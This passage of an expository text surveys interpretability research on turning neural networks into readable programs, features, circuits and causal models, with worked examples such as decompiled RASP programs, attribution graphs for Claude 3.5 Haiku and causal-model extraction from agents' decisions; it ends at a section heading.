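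The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a model with one layer became a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed the parts of the computation that made little difference to the output when disabled. Both programs shrank to the same three lines. The first line averages all the symbols seen so far, which gives each symbol's share of the string. The second uses the shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction.

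Another program copies strings in which no token occurs twice. Suppose the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23. The program finds the token that followed 23 in the original string, which is 6, and writes it next. Interpretability researchers had already found attention heads that work this way in language models and named them induction heads.

The models were small, with one to four layers, one to four attention heads per layer and 16 to 256 activations per position. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They considered a decompilation successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program's output matched the model's at every position that counts.

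| Tasks | Did a model work on longer inputs? | Did decompilation succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting, majority and copying without repeats | Yes | Yes |
| Copying with repeats, parity and binary addition | No | No |
| Nine formal languages, including brackets nested at most 2, 4 or 12 deep | Yes | Yes |
| Five formal languages, including brackets nested at most 3 deep | Yes | No |
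| Three other formal languages | No | No |

A formal language here is a set of strings defined by a rule, and the model had to predict which symbols could come next. Decompilation failed for five of the models that worked on longer inputs because the method could not simplify their layer normalisation without changing the outputs. Task complexity probably does not explain these failures, since decompilation succeeded for brackets nested up to 12 deep but failed for brackets nested up to 3 deep.

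The random starting weights matter too. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in random seed, and recovered the same program from all ten. For counting, only one model in ten worked on longer inputs, and it was the only one they could decompile. The main results come from the model that handled longer inputs best on each task, so they show that trained transformers can implement short programs, but not that they usually do.

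The number of lines understates the size of some programs. A single "select" between tokens can use a table with an entry for each pair of tokens, which means 22,500 entries for a vocabulary of 150. Where possible, the method replaces the table with a simple rule, such as "the tokens are equal", but the program for sorting keeps a learned table that a person has to inspect. The 90% threshold also allows a program to differ from the network in some cases. Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the pruning to trace how the match declines as the program gets shorter, and chose the shortest program above the threshold.

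They do not expect a whole language model to have a simple RASP program, because the model's training data are too varied. It might contain short programs for particular tasks, but they have not tested this.

Another proposal avoids decompiling arbitrary networks by starting from a program. In May 2026, Sutra's developer claimed on an online forum that programs in this language compile into a graph of vector operations, that training adjusts the graph's parameters, and that the adjusted values go back into the source code. Recompiling this code should reproduce the trained behaviour to within floating-point precision.

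The developer describes this as a proof of concept for specific parameters, not yet a procedure for programs in general. Decompiling other compatible networks and formal verification are still only plans. The developer also accepts that a successful round trip doesn't show that the variable names still describe what the variables represent. The labelled units in KBANN have the same problem after training.

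### Inputs that nobody tested

Unless a translation is exact, its fidelity score covers only a sample of inputs. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives 1,048,576 possible combinations, and its replacement is tested on 10,000 of them and agrees with the network on all 10,000. Each of the other 1,038,576 combinations could produce a yes or a no, so 2^1,038,576 functions would pass the same test. Ruling any of them out requires an assumption about how the untested inputs relate to the tested ones.

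Random sampling provides such an assumption. If a replacement chosen in advance disagrees with the network on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that 300 random inputs reveal no disagreement is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Three hundred agreements are therefore good evidence that fidelity is at least 99% on inputs from the same source. Like TREPAC's guarantee, this evidence cannot rule out a rare kind of input on which the replacement always fails, and it does not cover inputs from a different source.

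Measured fidelity does not always depend on the source of the inputs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which extracts copies of random forests instead of neural networks, finds that fidelity on uniformly random inputs is often very close to fidelity on real test data. But random forests on small tables of data are a favourable case. Uniformly random images look like noise, so a replacement could match the network on nearly all of them and still differ on photographs.

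A four-layer model studied by Huang and colleagues copied 100% of the test strings of up to 50 tokens and 0% of those between 101 and 150. A program that copies strings correctly would therefore have perfect fidelity to this model on the short strings and none on the long ones. When the researchers required a match only up to length 50, they could decompile three of six models that failed on longer inputs. But they could not use these programs to explain why the models failed, because the programs' outputs no longer matched the models' beyond length 50.

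## Finding readable parts inside a trained network

A replacement can match a network's outputs but reach them by different steps, so finding the network's own steps requires taking the network apart. Sharkey and colleagues call this reverse engineering, which means splitting the network into parts, working out what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right. They warn that a network's methods can be very unlike ours. For example, one small transformer learned to do modular addition, the kind people do with hours on a clock, using a Fourier transform, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

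Single units, attention heads and whole layers don't work well as readable parts, so some researchers split up the activations instead, some split up the weights, and others train networks that are easier to split into readable parts.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features as overlapping directions, one way to find them is to look for a set of directions that can rebuild any of the layer's activations from just a few directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns such a set. Its input is the list of activations x at one place in a language model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual form:

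f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f holds the activations of the autoencoder's hidden units, which researchers call latents. There are usually many more latents than activations in x, but the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each latent has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the latents that are on, plus a fixed offset. Training on a large body of text minimises

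loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets its weight. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

The two-unit layer from earlier, with its directions for French, cooking and code, illustrates the effect of this loss. An autoencoder with three latents in those same directions rebuilds a French text exactly with one latent on, for a loss of λ. A text about French cooking has activations (0.5, 0.866), and the French and cooking latents each come on at half strength. The reconstruction is then (0.25, 0.433), and the loss is 0.25 + λ. A fourth latent can take (0.5, 0.866) as its direction and rebuild the text exactly, while suitable biases keep the other latents off. The loss drops to λ. Although the language model has not changed, the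 autoencoder now has a latent for French cooking, and its "French" latent no longer responds to French recipes.

Leask and colleagues found similar behaviour in real models. They trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the number of latents grew. To find out what the extra latents were doing, they moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller autoencoder had missed that information entirely. Others made it worse because they duplicated latents already there.

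Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents can be broken down further, by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a first one. The second had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the original latents were not just combinations of the pieces it had found. They conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a complete list of basic features, and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

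The latents have no names when training ends. To label one, a researcher or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a description. To score the description, one can give it to a language model with a mixture of texts and ask which of them activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per latent. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. Only a quarter of the latents scored above 0.8. A typical label therefore has some connection to what the latent does but is a poor guide to exactly when it activates.

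Paulo and Belrose mainly wanted to know whether two autoencoders would learn the same latents. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to match each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, making the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a matched pair as shared if the two latents read from and wrote to similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular). On Pythia, a language model with 160 million weights, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% on Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights.

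Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Overlap was higher among autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty than among TopK ones, and lower among larger autoencoders.

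*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial explanation. In its experiments, the latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones each contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. However, groups of unstable latents often covered a small subspace that did reappear. If a model stores something as a position in a plane, for example, every run may recover the same plane but with different axes. Interpreting a single latent would then mean interpreting an axis that would be different in another run.

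Someone also has to choose the variables in a Bayesian network. The facts about pavements don't determine whether "wet" should be one variable or three degrees of dampness. But the designer chooses with a purpose in mind, and the variables then keep their meanings, whereas the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the random seed.

### Attribution graphs

A list of latents describes what is in the activations at one point, but not how one step leads to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing those steps in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feedforward networks rather than its own input. Each of its hidden units, called features in the paper, reads the activations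 at one layer and can help reproduce the output of the feedforward network at that layer and every later one. The loss again combines squared error with a sparsity penalty.

Replacing the feedforward networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest one for a small 18-layer transformer had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

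Since the match is imperfect, Ameisen and colleagues repair it for one prompt at a time. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they copy the original's attention patterns and normalisation. The repaired model then gives the original's exact outputs on that prompt. It is also simple in one important respect, because the total input to each feature t is now just a sum:

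input to t = Σₛ aₛ wₛ→ₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier node s, and wₛ→ₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Each term of the sum becomes an edge in an attribution graph. A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain. Researchers then group related features by hand.

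Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features both activate features that make the model more likely to say "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

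The researchers checked this in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

For the same question, a person could write a small Bayesian network with four variables: the city, the state, the kind of fact requested and the answer. Arrows would run from the city to the state, and from both the state and the kind of fact to the answer. The two graphs look alike, but their nodes are different kinds of things.

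| Node in the attribution graph | Nearest thing in the Bayesian network |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" features | The variable "city", observed to be Dallas |
| "Texas" features | One value, Texas, of the variable "state" |
| "Capital" and "say a capital" features | One value, capital, of the variable "kind of fact" |
| "Say Austin" features | One value, Austin, of the variable "answer" |
| Error nodes | None |

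Most nodes in the attribution graph therefore stand for single values of a variable, whereas a Bayesian network has one node for the whole variable. If the prompt mentions Oakland instead, the Bayesian network keeps its graph and its tables, and only the observation changes. Researchers need to draw a new attribution graph, with new nodes for California and Sacramento. An edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" gives the size of a contribution on one prompt, while the Bayesian network's table for "answer" covers every combination of state and kind of fact, including combinations that have never come up.

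A Bayesian network still includes its node for rain when it isn't raining, but an attribution graph normally shows only active features. It can therefore leave out a feature whose inactivity helps explain the output. In Haiku, features for declining to answer are on by default, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. When the model wrongly attempts an answer, the reason may be that a "can't answer" feature was off, which the graph won't show. Researchers can find that feature by comparing two prompts, if they already suspect what to look for.

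Attention causes more trouble because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened when the model computed its attention patterns.

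Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Another estimates the total, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98.

The network has features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, between the digits and their sum. It needs them because no feature can read two digits directly and respond only when their sum is 5. A feature adds up the contributions of its inputs and turns on if the total is positive. Let g(a, b) be that total when the digits are a and b. Then g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4), because both sides contain the same four contributions. If g is positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be positive for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither of those equals 5. A feature for the sum therefore needs an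 intermediate step, much as the rain network needed its hidden unit for a wet pavement with the sprinkler on.

The researchers could also check their labels for arithmetic features by running every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they had only examples of text to go on. For instance, they had thought the feature for 6 + 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They expect the problem to be worse in subjects less clear-cut than arithmetic.

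A graph that held for all prompts would resemble a Bayesian network more closely. The transcoder has fixed connections between features, but many strong ones link features that are never active together, so they never affect anything. Ameisen and colleagues filtered these out by weighting each connection by how often both features were active. Many more of the remaining connections made sense, although the weighting hides cases where one feature always keeps another off. Looking only at the features used to add numbers worked better.

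Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they were experts using a tool they had built. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that now lets other people draw such graphs for open-weights models. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions on which researchers from several laboratories have collaborated.

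### Splitting up the weights

Attribution graphs describe a stand-in for the network, and the stand-in could produce the same activations in a different way. The company Goodfire has tried to avoid this by splitting up the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

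W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

A subcomponent maps activations x to (V_c · x) U_c. It measures how much of the direction V_c is present in x and outputs a proportional amount of the direction U_c. ROME edits a fact by adding a correction of the same form to a matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

Any matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the training has to favour useful ones. Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements. The subcomponents, together with a leftover term, must add up to the original weights. Each subcomponent must be simple, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input. Removing any of the unneeded subcomponents, wholly or in part, should leave the output unchanged. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents are needed for each text.

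The last requirement is stricter than it may appear, because unneeded subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose two subcomponents are irrelevant to the current text, and one adds 5 to some output while the other subtracts 5. A test that removes everything unneeded at once would pass, but removing only one of them shifts the output by 5. An earlier version of the method removed random fractions of the subcomponents, which would shift the output here by about 1.7 on average. VPD instead searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most and trains against it.

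This should also discourage splitting, which is a problem with sparse autoencoders. Suppose the method made separate subcomponents for French in recipes and French in novels, both reading the same direction. On a novel, the recipe subcomponent would count as unneeded, but leaving it in would still add to the output, which training would penalise. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than with transcoders and a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of parts in use. Labels were about as easy to find for both methods.

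Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports that VPD split the 24 matrices of a language model with 67 million weights in four layers into about 10,000 subcomponents, many of which are active in recognisable contexts. For "the princess lost her crown", the subcomponents needed to predict "her" instead of "his" form two routes, one that carries information about gender from "princess" and another that detects the verb "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely. VPD also works on attention, which transcoders leave unexplained. For example, two subcomponents together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is", a function that the model spreads over several attention heads.

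To test whether a subcomponent's behaviour matched its label, the researchers edited one by hand. They chose one that recognised the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(", and rewrote its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then predicted a shocked face every time. Side effects on other text were about as small as with fine-tuning, although fine-tuning still performed better overall. This is better evidence than a successful ROME edit because the researchers chose the subcomponent for its apparent role and the model changed as expected from that role, but it is only one edit, and a fairly easy one to describe.

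The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the search for damaging combinations was important for identifying which subcomponents a prediction depended on, which casts some doubt on other published subnetworks. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that asking whether a method has found the distinct mechanisms in a real language model assumes that such mechanisms exist. The model studied is tiny by current standards, and Goodfire expects the technique to need more work before it can handle larger ones.

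### Training a network to be readable

OpenAI instead changed the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and it kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. With so few connections per unit, a model cannot easily spread one concept across many units.

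The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or subnetwork, that could still perform the task, by freezing as many units as possible at their average activations. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

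One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The subnetwork circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One unit in the first layer turns on for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies over the value of the second.
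3. That value makes the matching closing mark the more probable next token.

The parts involved have 41 connections to the network in total, including the nine used here, so a person could look at all of them. In an ordinary transformer, each unit would connect to hundreds or thousands of others.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give the same average as one among five, so extra items make a nested list look like a flat one. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Because nobody had noticed the error before, predicting it is much more convincing evidence for their description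 of the circuit than fitting known behaviour would be.

These subnetwork circuits resemble a Bayesian network more closely than an attribution graph does, because their connections stay the same for every input. The resemblance extends to single weights. No weight in the rain network described earlier matched a single fact, but *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model.

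The main drawback of sparse models is reduced capability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model more readable but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger improves both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models.

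Reading the sparse models is also slow. Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of what the sparse models compute remain unexplained. To help people understand existing models, Gao and colleagues have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other. A person could then read the sparse model in place of the ordinary one, but the results so far are preliminary.

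### Belief states in the activations

The parts described so far have activations rather than probabilities. Separate experiments, in which researchers knew the correct probabilities, provide evidence that transformers can hold probabilities too.

Suppose that rain, or the lack of it, carries over to the next day with probability 0.8, and that an observer sees only whether the pavement is wet. The pavement is wet with probability 0.927 on a rainy day and 0.275 otherwise, as in the earlier example. This is a hidden Markov model with two hidden states. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 for rain would reach one of these four beliefs after two days:

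| Pavement on days 1 and 2 | Probability of rain on day 2 |
|---|---|
| wet, wet | 0.869 |
| dry, wet | 0.536 |
| wet, dry | 0.165 |
| dry, dry | 0.033 |

The probability in the second column is the observer's belief state. It contains everything in the record that helps predict later days, so the observer can forget the record. With two hidden states, a belief state is a point on a line. With three, it is three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle.

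Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol produced by a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, without giving it the hidden states. They calculated the correct belief state after each sequence and plotted the belief states as points in the triangle, where they form a fractal. They then found a single linear map that sent the transformer's activations close to the correct points, reproducing the fractal.

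To test whether the activations merely contain the next-symbol probabilities in another form, Shai and colleagues used a second process in which different belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only further ahead. The activations still distinguished these states, although the researchers had to combine several layers to detect the difference.

This is the closest match so far between something in a neural network and something in a Bayesian network, but the activations match the output of inference rather than the tables. They contain the belief state of 0.536 but not the 0.8, 0.927 and 0.275 that produced it. To find out how often rain lasts until the next day, a person would still have to extract that number from the weights or work it out from many belief states. The researchers also fitted their map to the correct beliefs, so the method requires knowing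 the hidden Markov model beforehand, and nobody has such a model for ordinary text.

### Putting activations into words

Another approach describes activations in ordinary language instead of as lists of directions. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, one language model turns a set of activations into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description. The text replaces the latents of a sparse autoencoder, so readers don't have to label thousands of latents first. A sentence can also express a relation, such as who is deceiving whom, that a list of active features leaves out.

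The description can mislead a reader even when the reconstruction error is low. A low error shows that the description gave the second model information about the activations, but not that the words conveyed it through their usual meanings. If the first model mentioned Paris whenever a text was in French, the second could learn to rebuild the activations for French from the word "Paris", and a person reading the description would wrongly think that the activations represented a city. A description can also include false details that the second model ignores, and the reconstruction error would not reveal them.

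## Recovering an explicit model from a network's answers and actions

Anyone who can use a network can observe its answers and actions, even if its owner keeps the weights private. Rule-extraction methods such as TREPAN use these observations to imitate the network. A more ambitious aim is to recover a model of the network's subject, such as a Bayesian network of the weather and the pavement. Researchers have proved that this is possible for agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) if they are competent enough. To recover such a model from a language model, researchers mostly question it directly.

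### Competence under interventions

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. A controller that kept working after any such rewiring would need information about what each mechanism does.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this intuition into a theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score, its utility, which depends on the decision and the state of the environment. An experimenter intervenes on the environment, for example by setting a variable to a certain value, and tells the agent about the intervention. The experimenter can also announce a mixture, in which one of several interventions occurs at random. The agent's regret is the gap between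 its expected utility and the highest it could have achieved.

If an agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its decisions determine a causal Bayesian network of the environment, whose arrows correctly predict the effects of interventions. The network covers every variable that affects the utility directly or indirectly, including those that matter only as evidence for the agent's decision. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, as when one variable changes how much another fluctuates but leaves its average exactly the same.

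Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is reputed to prove something similar, shows only that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state. Such a function could be trivial.

### Finding where the best action switches

Suppose a program decides each morning whether to lay mats on the pavement, without seeing the pavement, the rain or the sprinkler. Compared with leaving the mats indoors, laying them gains 2 points if the pavement is wet and loses 1 point if it is dry. The mats don't affect whether the pavement is wet. If it is wet with probability p, laying the mats gains 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so laying them is better whenever p is above one third.

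An experimenter wants to know how often the pavement is wet when there is no rain and the sprinkler is off. (Controlling the rain would require a simulation, but the example is simpler that way.) The experimenter announces a mixture. With probability q, there will be no rain and no sprinkler, and nobody will touch the pavement. Otherwise, somebody will hose it until it is wet. If q is small, the program lays the mats. If q is 1, it doesn't. The two choices are equally good when

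q(3p − 1) + 2(1 − q) = 0

If the program stops laying mats at q = 0.702, this equation gives p = 0.05, which is the entry in the pavement's probability table. The other three entries are above one third, so the experimenter mixes those cases with a pavement that somebody has dried:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Other half of the mixture | Value of q at the switch | P(wet) recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
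| yes | on | forced dry | 0.337 | 0.99 |
| yes | off | forced dry | 0.370 | 0.90 |
| no | on | forced dry | 0.417 | 0.80 |
| no | off | forced wet | 0.702 | 0.05 |

The table also shows which variables are parents. With the sprinkler kept off, rain raises the recovered probability from 0.05 to 0.90, so an arrow must run from rain to the pavement.

To find the probability of rain, r, the experimenter holds the sprinkler off and leaves the rain to chance. The switch occurs at q = 0.855, which gives a probability of 0.22 that the pavement is wet. From the table already recovered, 0.90r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.22, so r = 0.2. Repeating the test with the sprinkler on gives 0.2 again, so the sprinkler is not a parent of rain. A similar test recovers the sprinkler's probability of 0.3.

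The experimenter has recovered all six probabilities and the arrows from decisions about mats alone, because the interventions supplied constraints that were missing in the small rain network. That network answered only one kind of query, so its weights left most of these probabilities undetermined.

Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds each switch by trying random values of q and counting how often the agent chooses each action. In the no-rain, no-sprinkler case, the program would lay mats for about 70.2% of those values. The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their parents, using each recovered table to find the next.

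### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents have some regret, which blurs the switch. Suppose the program's choices may cost it up to 0.1 points on average compared with the best choice. It might then switch a little too early or too late. Even if it happened to switch at exactly the right places, the experimenter could no longer be sure of that, and each entry would become a range:

| Rain | Sprinkler | True P(wet) | Range the experimenter can infer |
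|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.99 | 0.89 to 1 |
| yes | off | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| no | on | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| no | off | 0.05 | 0.003 to 0.098 |

Without rain, the ranges for sprinkler on and off are far apart, so the arrow from the sprinkler is certain. With rain, the ranges overlap, so if the sprinkler made a difference only on rainy days, the method would leave its arrow out. In general, too, the recovered graph has no false arrows but may lack those that represent weak effects. For small regret, the worst-case error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, so halving the regret roughly halves the width of the ranges.

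Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal Bayesian network can compute low-regret decisions for any intervention and any utility that depends on the same variables. A sufficiently robust policy and a causal model therefore contain the same information about the environment. So training can't produce such a policy if the data and the training method's assumptions don't determine the causal structure. Records of smoke and fire alone, for example, don't determine which causes the other.

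They tested the extraction on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, an arrow from one to the other, and a choice between two actions. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse action was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the algorithm still found the arrow's direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation computed the agent's decisions from the true model, so the experiment did not test whether a trained neural network would be robust enough for the algorithm to work.

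### What the experimenter has to know

The method depends on knowing the agent's utility. If mats on a wet pavement gained only 1 point, the same switch at q = 0.702 would imply a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.05. In this small example, the experimenter could check the points by mixing a forced wet pavement with a forced dry one. But Levine notes that behaviour does not determine both the goal and the model without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and model lead to the same behaviour.

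The experimenter also needs a list of the variables and must be able to intervene on each of them, but does not need to observe them. The concepts must therefore be chosen before the translation starts. In a medical example from Richens and Everitt, the hidden variables are two diseases that doctors can cure but cannot detect directly. An observer who already knows that there are two diseases could work out how common they are and which one causes the other by watching how a doctor's prescriptions for pain relief change after each cure.

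Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not change the environment variables that affect its utility. Mats that soaked up the rain would violate this assumption. They expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

The number of tests could be a more serious obstacle. To find one variable's table, the proof holds the other variables at fixed values. With thirty yes-or-no variables, the other twenty-nine have 2²⁹ (about 537 million) possible settings. A practical method would have to use the arrows missing from the graph to avoid testing most of these settings. The proof also assumes unlimited exact queries. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if each returned only one action sampled from the agent's policy.

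An ordinary neural network is unlikely to have low regret under every intervention on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer changes to still reveal part of the causal structure, but we cannot tell from their theorem which part.

### Agents that pursue goals over many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has a finite set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The experimenter varies the agent's goals instead of the environment.

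A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a sequence might be to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem covers agents whose probability of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is the permitted failure rate.

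Suppose each push on a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3, and a robot has learned to deal with the door. An experimenter lets the robot choose between two goals, both of which require it to push the door ten times, returning to the door after each attempt. The first goal is met if the door opens at most r times, and the second if it opens more than r times. The two goals begin with different actions, so the robot's first move shows which one it chose.

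| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

The best robot switches from the second goal to the first at r = 3. It would do so only if the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the experimenter can infer that range from the switch. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose either goal at r = 2 and at r = 3, because the worse goal has more than half the better one's chance of success, so it might switch at 2, 3 or 4. More pushes would narrow the range, because the proportion of successes varies less over a longer run.

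In general, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, counting the first action and two sub-goals per push. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.20 with ten pushes and 0.02 with 1,000. Even an agent that usually fails therefore reveals an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at 1,000 pushes is 0.0014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could know nothing about the transition.

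Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes always chooses optimally, its choices place no useful limits on the probabilities of what its actions will lead to. To get a door open with one action, for example, a robot needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They tested a simpler version of the algorithm in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Ten agents at each level of experience learned from a record of random actions, and the algorithm then questioned them with goals of increasing depth. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell with both experience and depth:

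| Steps of experience | Error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped little once the agent's knowledge was the limit. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still improved as they became more competent. An error of 0.031 may be less impressive than it looks. The 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1, so if the reported error is an average over all of them, a table filled with zeros would have an error of 0.05.

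The agents also chose by planning with an explicit model they had estimated from experience. The algorithm had no access to that model, so recovering it from choices alone was a real test. But the experiment provides no evidence about the networks people would most want to translate, those that learn to act without building such a model.

The algorithm recovers less causal knowledge than the method for interventions. It finds the probability of each next state, but if a state includes both rain and a wet pavement, these probabilities usually don't show which causes the other within the same step. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

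### Facts about the environment, not about the network

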